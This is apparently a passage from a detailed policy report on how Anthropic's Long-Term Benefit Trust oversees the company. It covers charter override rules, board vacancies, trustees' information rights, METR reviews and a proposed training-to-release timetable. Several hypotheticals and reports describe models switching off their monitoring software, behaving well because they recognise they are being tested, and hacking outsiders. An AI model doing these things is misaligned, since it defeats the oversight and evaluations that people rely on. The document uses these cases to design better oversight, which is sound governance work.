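Enforcing a trust is different from overriding its trustees. An enforcer asks a court to make the trustees follow the trust document, but cannot substitute their own judgement for the trustees'. An enforcer could sue if LTBT trustees sold their votes, but a suit should fail if the trustees had honestly elected a director whom the enforcer disliked.

Anthropic and its larger long-term stockholders enforce the LTBT's rules. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), a critic worried that stockholders could use this as a loophole to control the trustees. The critic partly withdrew the point after an independent person explained that such a clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its rules.

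That reply deals with the fear that stockholders will harass diligent trustees, but not with the problem of trustees who do too little. Anthropic and its investors have a motive to sue trustees who are too strict, but hardly any to sue trustees who are too lax. If the trustees ignored clear evidence that their directors were letting a dangerous model through, Anthropic would have to sue its own overseers for being too lenient with it, or investors would have to pay for a lawsuit intended to delay a profitable product.

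A trust agreement could correct this by naming an enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a university or a retired judge, and setting aside money for legal costs. The enforcer would need the right to see the trustees' minutes in order to discover any failure and sue over it.

### An empty seat on the board

When all the seats on Anthropic's board are filled, the trust's directors can win a vote four to three. Jay Kreps's resignation left three directors on each side, and the pre-listing charter's tie-break effectively gave Dario Amodei two votes, so a united trust side would have lost four to three. As loops explained, the tie-break applied only if the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest.

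It is unclear whether the tie-break survived the listing, for which Anthropic adopted a new charter. No published account of that charter mentions a casting vote. If Anthropic dropped the rule, ordinary Delaware law applies, under which a tied motion fails because it needs a majority of the directors present.

The difference matters less than it might seem. Suppose the trust's three directors want to stop a model and the other three want to continue.

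| Motion before the board | If the chief executive breaks ties | If a tie defeats the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run that is already under way | Fails | Fails |
| Approve a training run that needs the board's consent | Passes | Fails |

Without a casting vote, the vacancy hurts whichever side needs the board to act. If managers can start a training run without the board, the run continues with or without a casting vote. The tie-break decides the outcome only if a run or a release needs the board's approval, and Kevin Frazier found no such requirement in the prospectus.

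The trustees could have avoided the problem by replacing Kreps promptly. They had also been slow before: *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized them in 2024 for not filling the seat of an earlier director, Luke Muehlhauser. Good directors for such a company are hard to find, and a careful search takes months, but the trustees could keep a list of candidates who have already agreed to serve for a short time.

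Anthropic could also change the voting rule so that the trust's directors always have four votes in total, however many are in office. If one seat were empty, the other three directors would each have one and a third votes. Delaware law lets a charter give directors unequal votes, and the chief executive's tie-break is already an example of this.

### Overriding the trust before the listing

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that stockholders could override the LTBT. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a passage describing "failsafe" provisions, which allowed changes to the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if large enough supermajorities of stockholders agreed. The required supermajorities were to rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the numbers.

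The critic who wrote that post obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. The charter required approval from stockholders, at a set threshold, and from at least 75% of the board to change the articles on the trust's share. The board requirement gave the trust little protection in 2024, when its trustees had elected only one director. On a full board of seven, though, 75% means six directors. Others choose only three of the seven, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have to agree to weaken the trust.

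loops read the amended charter of September 2026 and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting its special share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's 2023 announcement, but two documents govern the trust. The charter sets out what the special share can do, and the trust agreement determines who the trustees are and how they may use the share. People with no power over the share may still be able to change the trust that owns it, so loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

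### The rules since the listing

Anthropic made the agreement public on October 26, 2026, four days after Bilanz had called its rules undisclosed. Rijo (2026) listed the trust and founder agreements among the prospectus's 33 exhibits in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, but most reporters concentrated on the founders' votes. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on November 20.

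Four procedures can end or limit the special powers:

| Who acts | What they can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | End the trust's role | A vote of 85% |
| The trust | Give up its role | Approval by Anthropic's board |
| The board's nominating committee and the staff | Block the appointment of one designated director, or that director's removal without cause | The committee withholds approval, and the staff vote against the trustees |
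| The founders | Give up their own 50.1% vote | At least ten years after the listing |

The founders' vote also ends automatically once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

The 85% figure comes from 凤凰网's account of a TechCrunch article. That account mentions the vote when describing what happens after the founders' control ends. It is unclear from the account whether the same threshold applies before then, or whether the founders' special share counts towards the 85%.

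If the founders' 50.1% of the vote counts, nobody can reach 85% without them, and they would need about 70% of the remaining votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9). If only ordinary voting shares count, the founders together hold roughly a seventh of the votes, so outside investors would need nearly every other share to reach 85%. That estimate uses Lichtenberg's count of about 240 million shares per founder and assumes that Amazon, Google and the other holders of non-voting stock own a little over a third of the company. The founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, but they may keep some of the votes attached to it, because Rijo found that two charities that own stock have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

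The founders cannot abolish the trust alone, and investors would struggle to do it without them. The trust's role may end more easily if the trust surrenders it. The board must approve, but the trustees elect most of the board. If the company convinced a majority of trustees that the trust had outlived its purpose, the directors they elected could agree to end it. The trustees of Reuters waived their ownership limit in 2007 after hearing a similar argument.

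The clause on the designated director matters more from day to day. Suppose the trust's three directors vote to stop a model, but the designated director votes with the founders' three directors, and the halt fails by four to three. The trustees then try to replace the designated director solely for disagreeing with them. The committee withholds its approval, the staff vote to keep the director, and the model goes ahead.

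Neither the founders nor the staff can use the clause in the other direction, to remove a designated director who votes with the trustees. Because the clause protects whoever holds the seat, the appointment matters most.

The voters in such a ballot hold a class of stock that Anthropic issues to employees other than the founders. They lose it if they join a competitor, according to Rijo. That stops rivals from acquiring votes by hiring shareholders, but employees who leave for another developer because of safety concerns also lose their vote.

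Lichtenberg wrote that the trust's share has no expiry date, whereas 凤凰网 described ways to end it. Both can be right, since a vote can end the share but no date ends it automatically. Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees can overrule the trust is true of the designated seat, but it would be an exaggeration if it meant that they could dissolve the trust or reverse any decision it makes. These reports all rest on a preliminary prospectus, which Anthropic was still revising in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17. According to Zinner, the final version kept the trust's four seats and the extra approval for one of them.

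KSL reported that when the founders' special share disappears, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. With seven seats, an outsider who won every contested election would need two annual meetings to gain a majority. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors of a staggered board like this only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise, so the trustees' power to remove a director without cause would then depend on the charter's exact wording.

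### Is the trust powerless?

In a 2024 post, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) might be powerless. At the time, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or disclosed how many stockholders it took to override the trust. If the threshold was low and the largest stockholders were friendly to management, the trustees would keep their powers only as long as management approved of how the trustees used them.

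*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that the critic's concerns all still stood in some form, and that finding nothing bad in the charter was only "a small positive update". That conclusion was reasonable at the time, because outsiders could not see the agreement that contained the override.

Later developments have addressed much of this criticism. According to Zinner, the trust has been entitled to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their stock carries no general voting rights. The reported 85% threshold is extremely high for a listed company, where many small shareholders never vote. Stokel-Walker also judged the structure very hard to change because several parties would have to agree.

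The remaining criticism concerns whether the trustees use their power. There is no public record of them removing a director, or electing one whom the founders opposed. They also went without their majority for months because they left a vacancy unfilled. If nobody exercises a power, outsiders can hardly tell it from no power at all, even if it is safe from stockholders. The founders would also have few reasons to attack a trust that had never opposed them, so its survival so far is weak evidence that it could survive a dispute.

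### Lifetime trustees at Tata

India's Tata Trusts have a power closer to a veto than the LTBT's, and their trustees have recently fallen out over how long trustees should serve. The trusts are charities that own about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company of a group that includes Air India and Tata Consultancy Services. The two largest trusts can together nominate a third of Tata Sons' directors. Under a consent rule, the board cannot make certain major decisions unless a majority of those nominees vote in favour.

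The power of the trusts became famous in October 2016, when the board of Tata Sons removed its chairman, Cyrus Mistry, after disputes that included how far he had to consult the trusts. His family, which owned about 18% of the company, fought the removal in court for more than four years. In 2021, India's Supreme Court upheld both the removal and the nominees' special votes.

Ratan Tata, who had led the Tata Trusts for decades, died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel Tata became chairman. Many trustees had served fixed terms until then, but within days the trustees resolved to reappoint anyone whose term ended, with no time limit. They also decided to review each year any nominee on the Tata Sons board who had reached 75.

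The review caused the first open split. In September 2025 the trustees considered whether to keep Vijay Singh, a 77-year-old former defence secretary, on the Tata Sons board. Noel Tata and Venu Srinivasan were in favour, but four other trustees, including Cyrus's cousin Mehli Mistry, were against. Singh resigned from the board but remained a trustee. His departure reduced the number of nominees from three to two. A majority now required both, so either nominee could block a decision that needed their special votes.

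Six weeks later, Mistry's own term as a trustee was ending. His supporters argued that the 2024 resolution guaranteed his renewal. A few days earlier, he had approved Srinivasan's reappointment on the condition that everyone be treated the same way. But Noel Tata, Srinivasan and Singh voted against renewing his term, which was enough to end his service. In early November he wrote to the other trustees that he would leave.

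Nobody has proved that the three were punishing him for the September vote, but he lost his seat within two months of helping to force out a colleague, partly because of that colleague's vote. Renewable terms create the danger that trustees will deny a colleague another term because of how he voted, and that danger arose here even though the body had resolved to abolish such terms. A promise of life tenure does little to protect a trustee who has lost the majority's support if the trustees themselves interpret the promise.

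Meanwhile, the government of Maharashtra, where the trusts are based, issued an ordinance that limited permanent trustees to a quarter of a trust's board, unless the trust's deed provided otherwise, and capped other terms at five years. It took effect in September 2025. Under that limit, a board of seven can have one permanent trustee. In November the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust, one of the two largest trusts, cut Srinivasan's new life term to three years. It also appointed two trustees for three-year terms, including Noel Tata's son Neville.

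The Maharashtra rule applied to thousands of trusts, and nobody has shown that the state aimed it at Tata. But in a few weeks it did what no shareholder of Tata Sons could have done. A legislature can override private trustees regardless of their agreement, so rules on terms of office protect a veto holder far better against the company and its investors than against the state.

### Terms and removal in Denmark

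Under Danish law, removal depends more on a public authority than on what trustees think of each other. An industrial foundation has no owners or members who could dismiss its directors. The Danish Business Authority supervises most such foundations under a 2014 act and can remove a director who should have resigned but has not. The grounds include bankruptcy, conduct that makes the director unworthy of the post, long illness, and having proved clearly unfit. The director can challenge the removal in court.

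The authority is an outsider that can remove directors only for cause. It checks whether they obey the law and the foundation's charter, and leaves business decisions to them. For instance, it could not dismiss the directors of Novo Nordisk's foundation for wanting a new company board in 2025. The authority also controls the override, because directors need official consent to change the foundation's charter or dissolve it. The LTBT has no such safeguard, because its trustees can surrender their role if the company's board agrees.

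The law does not fix how long directors serve. A code from the Danish Committee on Foundation Governance recommends renewable terms of two to four years. It also recommends that foundations set and publish an age limit, and that each board evaluate its own work every year. Foundations may depart from the code, but the law requires them to explain why.

The code asks for at least two independent directors on a board of five to eight. A director does not count as independent after 12 years on the board, or within three years of working as an executive of the foundation or its main company. Long-serving directors can stay, so the foundation keeps their experience but also has to find newer members. The code also advises against letting most of the foundation's directors sit on the board of the company it owns. OpenAI's foundation did not meet this standard in October 2025.

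The LTBT's one-year terms are shorter than the Danish minimum, but trustees can be reappointed without limit, so one could serve far longer than 12 years. An age limit would be harder to justify for an AI developer, because a limit of 70 would have excluded Ben Bernanke, who was 72 when he joined the LTBT. Age limits remove people without insulting them, which spared many Danish boards the kind of quarrel that Tata had over Singh. A limit on total service does this too, without excluding new trustees because of their age.

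Copying the Danish authority for AI would bring back the problem of a government that wants faster progress. The list of grounds for dismissal and the right to go to court give some protection, since an official who wanted to dismiss a cautious trustee would have to persuade a judge that caution made the trustee unfit. But this protection depends on how strong the courts are, and if a trustee took a year to win the case, the company would already have released the model by the time the trustee returned.

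## What trustees may see, and when

Trustees need to learn of a model's dangers early enough to act, even if nobody can dismiss them for stopping it. Four kinds of rights to information can help. A right to ask lets trustees demand a document or an answer. A right to receive requires the company to send them certain things, such as every safety report, without being asked. A right to advance notice requires the company to tell them about a decision a fixed time before making it. A right to check lets them have outsiders test the company's account, for instance by rerunning an experiment.

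Suppose a developer's engineers find in March that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and the company plans to release the model in May. Trustees who can only request information probably won't ask about a fault they don't know about. If the company must send them a safety report every quarter, they may not read about the fault until June, after the release. Two weeks' notice of the release would alert them in time, but management would assure them that engineers had fixed the problem. To know whether that was true, they would need someone from outside the company to test the model.

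### Why management's summary is not enough

Most boards work from papers that management has written. That is tolerable for a budget, because auditors check the accounts afterwards. With a dangerous model, the people who write the summary often want to go ahead, and they choose which tests to mention and what counts as a failure. They can mislead trustees without lying, for example by reporting the model's success rate on one try at a hacking task and leaving out a much higher rate on 20 tries.

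Managers can also be wrong about their own company. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's automatic filters against biological weapons were off for 11 months on 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and downgraded its verdict from February. If its managers did not know about the gap in February, they could not have told the trustees about it, but somebody checking the filters' logs might have noticed.

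Explanations are even less reliable. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this in a list of complaints, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces along with Dario Amodei's reply. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Trustees who had accepted the letter's explanation would have seen an engineering mistake and no reason to use their veto.

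Executives may also hold things back, as OpenAI's directors believed Altman had done when they dismissed him in 2023.

Trustees cannot solve this by reading everything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August spends more than 65 pages on one threat, misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The argument has eight main claims, two of which have four subclaims each. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Part-time trustees will always depend on a summary, so somebody who answers to them should write it.

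### What Anthropic's trustees can ask for

Morley and colleagues explained that an agreement with the company lets the LTBT's trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as keeping customers' information confidential, or if the expense or effort would be clearly unreasonable and manifestly greater than the benefit to the trust.

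The exception for expense looks hard to abuse, because the company would have to show that the request was plainly out of proportion. The exception for customers could matter more, because a model that does something dangerous outside a test may well be working for a customer, and the records belong partly to that customer. The company could usually remove the names and hand over the rest, but the published description does not require this. Morley and colleagues gave these two exceptions only as examples and did not say who decides whether an exception applies. If the company decides, it can withhold a document and leave the trustees to sue, which takes much longer than launching a product.

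The trustees might learn more from the four directors they elect, who can see the company's papers because they sit on its board, but it is less clear whether those directors may pass the papers on. Delaware courts have generally presumed that a stockholder may see what its director sees if everyone understands that the director represents that stockholder. Anthropic could reply that its directors serve the whole company. Directors also don't always share what they know. In 2025, some of Tata's trustees complained that the nominees on the Tata Sons board told them too little.

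As a stockholder, the trust can also ask to inspect the company's books for a proper purpose. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, this right has mostly covered formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A trustee who wants test logs would need to rely on the trust's agreement with the company.

### What Anthropic must tell its trustees

In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust's right to advance notice covers actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Transferring a sufficiently capable model, an example loops gave, fits that description. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice for a transfer of stock with at least half of the votes. The critic who found the clause would have preferred a threshold of 2%.

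Five days, which may include a weekend, would give the trustees time to meet and call their directors, but hardly enough to find a new one. Anthropic has since amended its charter, so the period may have changed. No published example of these notices concerns training a model or releasing it to the public.

The company's safety policy mainly determines what the trustees learn about models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it should go ahead. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the trust, along with their decision and the internal criticism.

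Trustees have a right to receive these reports, but the reports come late. Under the version in force in 2025, executives had to share the equivalent reports with the trustees before moving forward with a deployment. The 2026 version has no such requirement in ordinary cases, and a Risk Report no longer accompanies each release. Trustees who relied on these reports alone might first read about a model months after the public started using it.

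Briefings may fill the gap. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic (2026) made regular briefings of the trust a formal requirement, and the policy lists model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses among the subjects. A trustee briefed on all of these every fortnight would be well informed, but the policy does not define "regularly" or require a briefing before a decision.

The same April amendment gave the trust the right to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, public or private. Anthropic must arrange the review and selects the reviewers, but the trust has to approve them.

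In one situation the policy also requires the trustees' consent. Anthropic might admit that AI systems like its own put the world at high risk, but argue that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models. If this argument, which the policy calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This requirement is the closest the LTBT comes to a veto over development, since the company lacks the approval it needs if the trustees do nothing.

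However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. Executives who expected the trustees to refuse could base their case on a different argument. The policy is also voluntary, and the board must consult the trust before changing it but does not need the trust's agreement. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026. The trustees elect most of the board, so if they noticed in time, they could probably resist a change that took away their rights.

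Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. The trust is not listed as a recipient. An engineer who thought the executives were ignoring a danger would be an excellent source for the trustees, so the company should send them these updates too.

Outsiders have little evidence of what the trustees think of these arrangements. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses itself against its charter, ends with two pages of commentary from the trust. Anthropic intends to publish the report annually, so the trustees could say each year whether they received what they asked for.

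### What OpenAI's committee sees

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the SSC would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on how the company monitored models after release. Company leaders would also brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging dangerous capabilities, added that the committee could require reports and information from the leadership.

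Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, attends the company's board meetings as an observer and can also see the information the board receives about safety. This gives him some advance notice, because a board normally discusses a major launch before it happens. But much of what he sees there is again management's summary. Companies also commonly ask observers to leave while directors take legal advice, since an outsider's presence can make the advice harder to keep secret in court. A discussion of whether a model is safe enough to release could easily include legal advice. It is not public whether OpenAI can exclude Kolter in this way.

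| Right | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| To ask | Any information reasonably appropriate to its purpose, with exceptions | Reports and information from the leadership |
| To receive | Risk Reports after approval, and regular briefings | Regular reports on models before and after release |
| To have advance notice | Certain corporate acts, such as the transfer of a capable model | Briefings before major releases, and whatever the chair hears at board meetings |
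| To check | Outside review on request, by reviewers it has approved | No published right |

The trust seems to have stronger formal rights than the committee, particularly the right to check. But the committee may get faster answers in practice, because its requests for more data have, according to Kolter, delayed models. A question from an LTBT trustee doesn't delay a launch unless the company chooses to wait, so staff can put off answering it.

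Neither developer appears to have published a deadline for telling its overseers about an accident. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. It would be odd for trustees with a veto to learn of an incident later than the state does.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

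METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than most outsiders. On October 20, 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review covers Anthropic's argument, in its August report, that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July.

METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

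In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR used internal data to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR separately concluded that the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

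Trustees who had only the August report would therefore have underestimated the pace and overrated the monitoring. Outside reviewers corrected both errors, which is good evidence that they are worth having. METR was also willing to criticise Anthropic in public. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models.

The field is so small that personal ties are hard to avoid. For example, METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano was running when he joined the LTBT. A bigger concern is that Anthropic decides what METR sees. A reviewer that needs the company's goodwill to get access again has some reason to soften a harsh verdict, even if nobody pays for the review.

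The reviews also came late for anyone with a veto. METR's October verdict covered the situation in July, and METR called the risk low mainly for a reason that better models would undermine. Two weeks later, it found that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Trustees could not have applied the October verdict to the next model without a new review.

A clean review should reassure trustees more when the reviewers were more likely to find a problem. Suppose the trustees think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous before the review, and the reviewers never condemn a safe one. If the reviewers would catch a dangerous model 95% of the time, a clean review reduces the chance of danger to about 0.6% (0.005 ÷ 0.905). If they would catch it only half the time, the chance is still about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Trustees who think that releasing a dangerous model does 50 times as much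 harm as halting a safe one should halt the release if the chance of danger is above about 2%. They could therefore allow the release in the first case but not in the second. They should give METR's doubts about the methods at least as much weight as its best guess.

Trustees can rely on such reviewers for an honest reading of the evidence, but the trustees need better terms than METR had. They should choose the reviewers, set the questions, and receive the reviewers' full text directly, before anyone redacts it. The redactions protected Anthropic's secrets from competitors, which is no reason to withhold the redacted material from trustees who have promised confidentiality.

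Anthropic's policy already requires outside review of a significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the policy by the research institute GovAI, called this a very high bar. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected. Reviews like METR's may therefore become routine.

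Trustees could learn about a model sooner if embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, reported to them as well as to the public. These evaluators can look at a model during training, so the trustees would not have to wait for a published review. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not.

### Two editors who resigned

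Newspaper owners have shown how to get around a right of approval without breaking it. When Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981, he promised the British government that nobody would appoint or dismiss either editor without the approval of a majority of the papers' independent national directors. Harold Evans became editor of *The Times* that year. In March 1982 Murdoch asked him to resign. Evans refused for about a week and then resigned.

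Because Evans had resigned, the directors had no dismissal to vote on, though they could still approve or reject his successor, Charles Douglas-Home. They might have approved Evans's dismissal, since the paper was losing money and some of his senior colleagues wanted him to go. But the promise had been that independent people would judge the reasons for dismissing him, and they never formally did.

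Murdoch's News Corporation made a similar promise when it bought Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, in 2007. A special committee of five outsiders had to approve the appointment or removal of the paper's managing editor, who ran its news coverage. In April 2008, about four months after the takeover, executives persuaded the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, to leave and agreed terms with him. The committee learned of this only after he had agreed to resign, and it complained publicly that it should have heard earlier. It then approved Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had chosen as the paper's publisher, to replace him.

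Evans could have asked the national directors for help during the week in which he held out. Brauchli's committee had no chance to intervene, because it did not know there was anything to decide. In both cases the right of approval covered only formal dismissals, so the owner could achieve the same result with a private conversation.

A better rule would have applied from the time of that conversation. Anyone who asked an editor to leave, or began negotiating the terms, would have had to tell the committee within 24 hours. The resignation could not have taken effect for 14 days, and during that time a member of the committee would have spoken to the editor alone. The agreement could not have barred the editor from answering questions. Any resignation at the owner's request would have counted as a dismissal and needed approval.

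Such a notice rule would have helped the *Journal*'s committee most, because its members could have met Brauchli before he signed. The rule might not have kept either man in his job, because an editor whose owner wants him gone may prefer a generous settlement to years of hostility.

AI developers also depend on a few people whose departure trustees should hear about early. Anthropic's executives, for example, need the approval of its Responsible Scaling Officer for relevant decisions on models. If they wanted to replace the officer, they could ask that person to resign, as Murdoch asked Evans. The trustees would want to speak to the officer before a successor friendlier to the executives took over.

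The same reasoning applies to releases. By the time a company formally decides to launch a model, it may have promised customers a date and reserved the computers to run it. The company should notify trustees when managers make the first commitment that would be hard to reverse.

### Data monitoring committees

Medicine has a well-tested way to keep inconvenient results from a company until outsiders have seen them. In a typical large drug trial, half the patients receive the new drug and half a placebo. Neither the patients and their doctors nor the company knows who is getting which. If the company knew, it might change the trial to suit the drug.

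Somebody still has to notice if the drug is killing people, so a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result, reviews the data during the trial. At agreed intervals, an independent statistician breaks the blinding and prepares tables that compare the two groups. The committee discusses them without the company present, then recommends to the company that the trial continue, change or stop. The company normally does not see the comparison unless the trial stops.

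A charter written before the trial starts sets when the committee will look at the results and how strong the evidence must be. This matters because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a committee applied the usual 5% test of statistical significance at five evenly spaced points in a trial of a drug that made no difference, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference at least once. Committees therefore usually demand stronger evidence at the early checks. Trustees who look at a model's test results every two weeks have the same problem, and should decide in advance what results would make them stop development.

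Pfizer, for example, had spent about $800 million on the heart drug torcetrapib, and its executives praised the drug to investors on November 30, 2006. Two days later, the committee monitoring a trial of 15,000 patients reported 82 deaths among those taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others. Pfizer stopped the trial that day. Its executives could not have played down the deaths in a summary, because they had not seen the comparison.

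Trustees could have their own equivalent of the independent statistician, an evaluator with direct access to a model in training. The evaluator would send results straight to the trustees, on dates and by methods set beforehand. The trustees would then discuss the results without management in the room.

The comparison fails in several ways, though. Pfizer could run its trial blind, but an AI developer's own staff train and test the model and will normally know the results before any trustee. A trial also compares deaths in two similar groups, whereas a new model has no second group and no single number that everybody accepts as a measure of its danger.

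The timing of harm is different too. Patients in a trial fall ill one by one, so a committee can stop the trial after some deaths and prevent many more. A dangerous model might do no damage during months of tests and a great deal in its first week of release. It might also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

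Finally, a monitoring committee can usually only make recommendations. Drug companies follow them because a firm that kept giving patients a drug after being warned would face regulators, ethics committees and lawsuits. AI developers have much less to fear if they ignore advice, so a committee overseeing their models would need a veto.

### Secrets, security and share trading

A developer can give three respectable reasons for telling trustees less, and all three call for careful handling more than for silence.

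Trade secrets are the weakest of the three. The law protects a secret as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, and a company can share one under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection. Trustees who move to competitors are a real worry. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but more than two years after he left the LTBT. By then, much of what he had learned about Anthropic's methods must have been out of date. Trustees need to know what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, and they can often judge both without knowing the details of how it was trained.

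Security is a better reason to limit what trustees see. A trustee's laptop would be an easier target for foreign spies than a developer's servers. Trustees never need a copy of the model, and they can read the most sensitive papers in a secure room. But if the developer runs the room, it can record which documents they open and work out what worries them. An independent firm could run it instead.

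Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so it can hardly argue that five trustees are too many people to trust with them.

Government secrets are harder to share because the company cannot decide who sees them. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency to test what information its models can give about such weapons, and some of that work is classified. A trustee without a security clearance could learn only whether the government was satisfied. Members of JASON, the scientific group to which Christopher Stubbs belongs, usually have clearances, so a body can include one or two people able to read such results. They could not explain the results to trustees without clearances. The government can also withdraw a clearance, which gives it some influence over what each trustee can learn.

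Insider-trading law has applied to information about Anthropic's models since its shares began trading. News that the company will delay an important release could move the share price, so US law forbids a trustee who learns of it to trade on it or to tip off somebody who will. The company may still share such news with trustees, because the rule against telling selected investors first exempts people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

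Trustees who are banned from owning the company's shares could still use what they learn to profit from trading in other companies. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading in the securities of a similar company. He had learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and bet that the news would also lift the other company's share price. In the same way, a trustee who knew that Anthropic was about to halt a training run could profit by selling shares in a chip maker. Trustees should get approval before trading in the securities of any of the developer's rivals, suppliers or large customers.

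Confidentiality also makes it harder to get advice. A trustee with alarming test results cannot discuss them with a friend at a university. Lawyers and technical advisers need to sign confidentiality agreements before any dispute starts, or the trustees will spend the first days of the dispute on paperwork.

### A timetable from training to release

Suppose a developer plans a 120-day training run, and five trustees can veto training, internal use and release. Training continues unless the trustees object, but internal use and release need their consent. The trustees have chosen a team of outside evaluators, who work inside the company and report to them.

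| Day | What the trustees receive | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before training | The company's plan, with the computing power, the abilities it expects, the tests and the results that should stop the run | Whether to object, and whether to add any tests |
| Every 14 days during training | Test results from the evaluators, and a list of departures from the plan | Whether to halt the run |
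| Within 24 hours, at any time | Word of an escape, an attack, a failed safeguard or a request that a senior safety official leave | Whether to halt work during the investigation |
| 120, when training ends | The company's case for using the model internally | Which questions the evaluators should answer first |
| 127 | The evaluators' findings on whether the company can contain and monitor the model | Whether to allow internal use, and with what limits |
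| 150 | The evaluators' full report, which the company receives at the same time, and the company's own risk assessment | What each team must explain or repeat |
| 155 | Written answers from both teams | Whether they need more tests |
| 162 | A closed session with the evaluators, after management has made its case | Whether to allow release |
| 30 and 90 days after release | Records of misuse, accidents and failed safeguards | Whether to require changes or withdrawal |

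Reports during training show the trustees a trend that a final summary could leave out. Suppose the evaluators report on day 56 that the model tried to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 1,000 test runs, and on day 70 that it did so in 30. The engineers then change the training, and by day 120 the figure is zero. A final summary might mention only that last figure. Trustees who had seen the earlier ones would ask whether the change had removed the behaviour or the model had only learned to recognise the test, and they would have 42 days to find out.

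Those 42 days are the main drawback. The full evaluation takes 30 of them, the same period that outside reviewers get under Anthropic's policy to comment on a Risk Report. The whole wait matches the minimum six-week delay that Amodei announced in November 2026, so a leading developer can evidently manage it once. Waiting that long for every model would be harder, particularly if rivals did not. But the company would spend part of the six weeks on its own tests and launch preparations anyway, and the evaluators could finish sooner if they had already tested earlier versions during training.

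Developers also keep changing models after release, and a 42-day wait would be too long for a small correction. The trustees could exempt minor updates, as long as the evaluators decide which updates are minor. If the company decided, it could present its next major model as a minor update to the last one.

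## Support and protection when trustees act

Once trustees halt a model, the people who wanted it will try to reverse the decision, and they control most of the company's money, lawyers and staff. To hold out, trustees need more than the legal right to halt a model; they also need paid time for the dispute, their own staff and lawyers, a budget that management cannot cut, protection against lawsuits, permission to speak in public, and a plan for the days after the halt.

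OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they had little of this support, and they gave in and reinstated him within days. Dismissing a chief executive is different from halting a model, but this is the only open fight so far between a leading AI developer's management and the people overseeing it.

### What OpenAI's directors did not know

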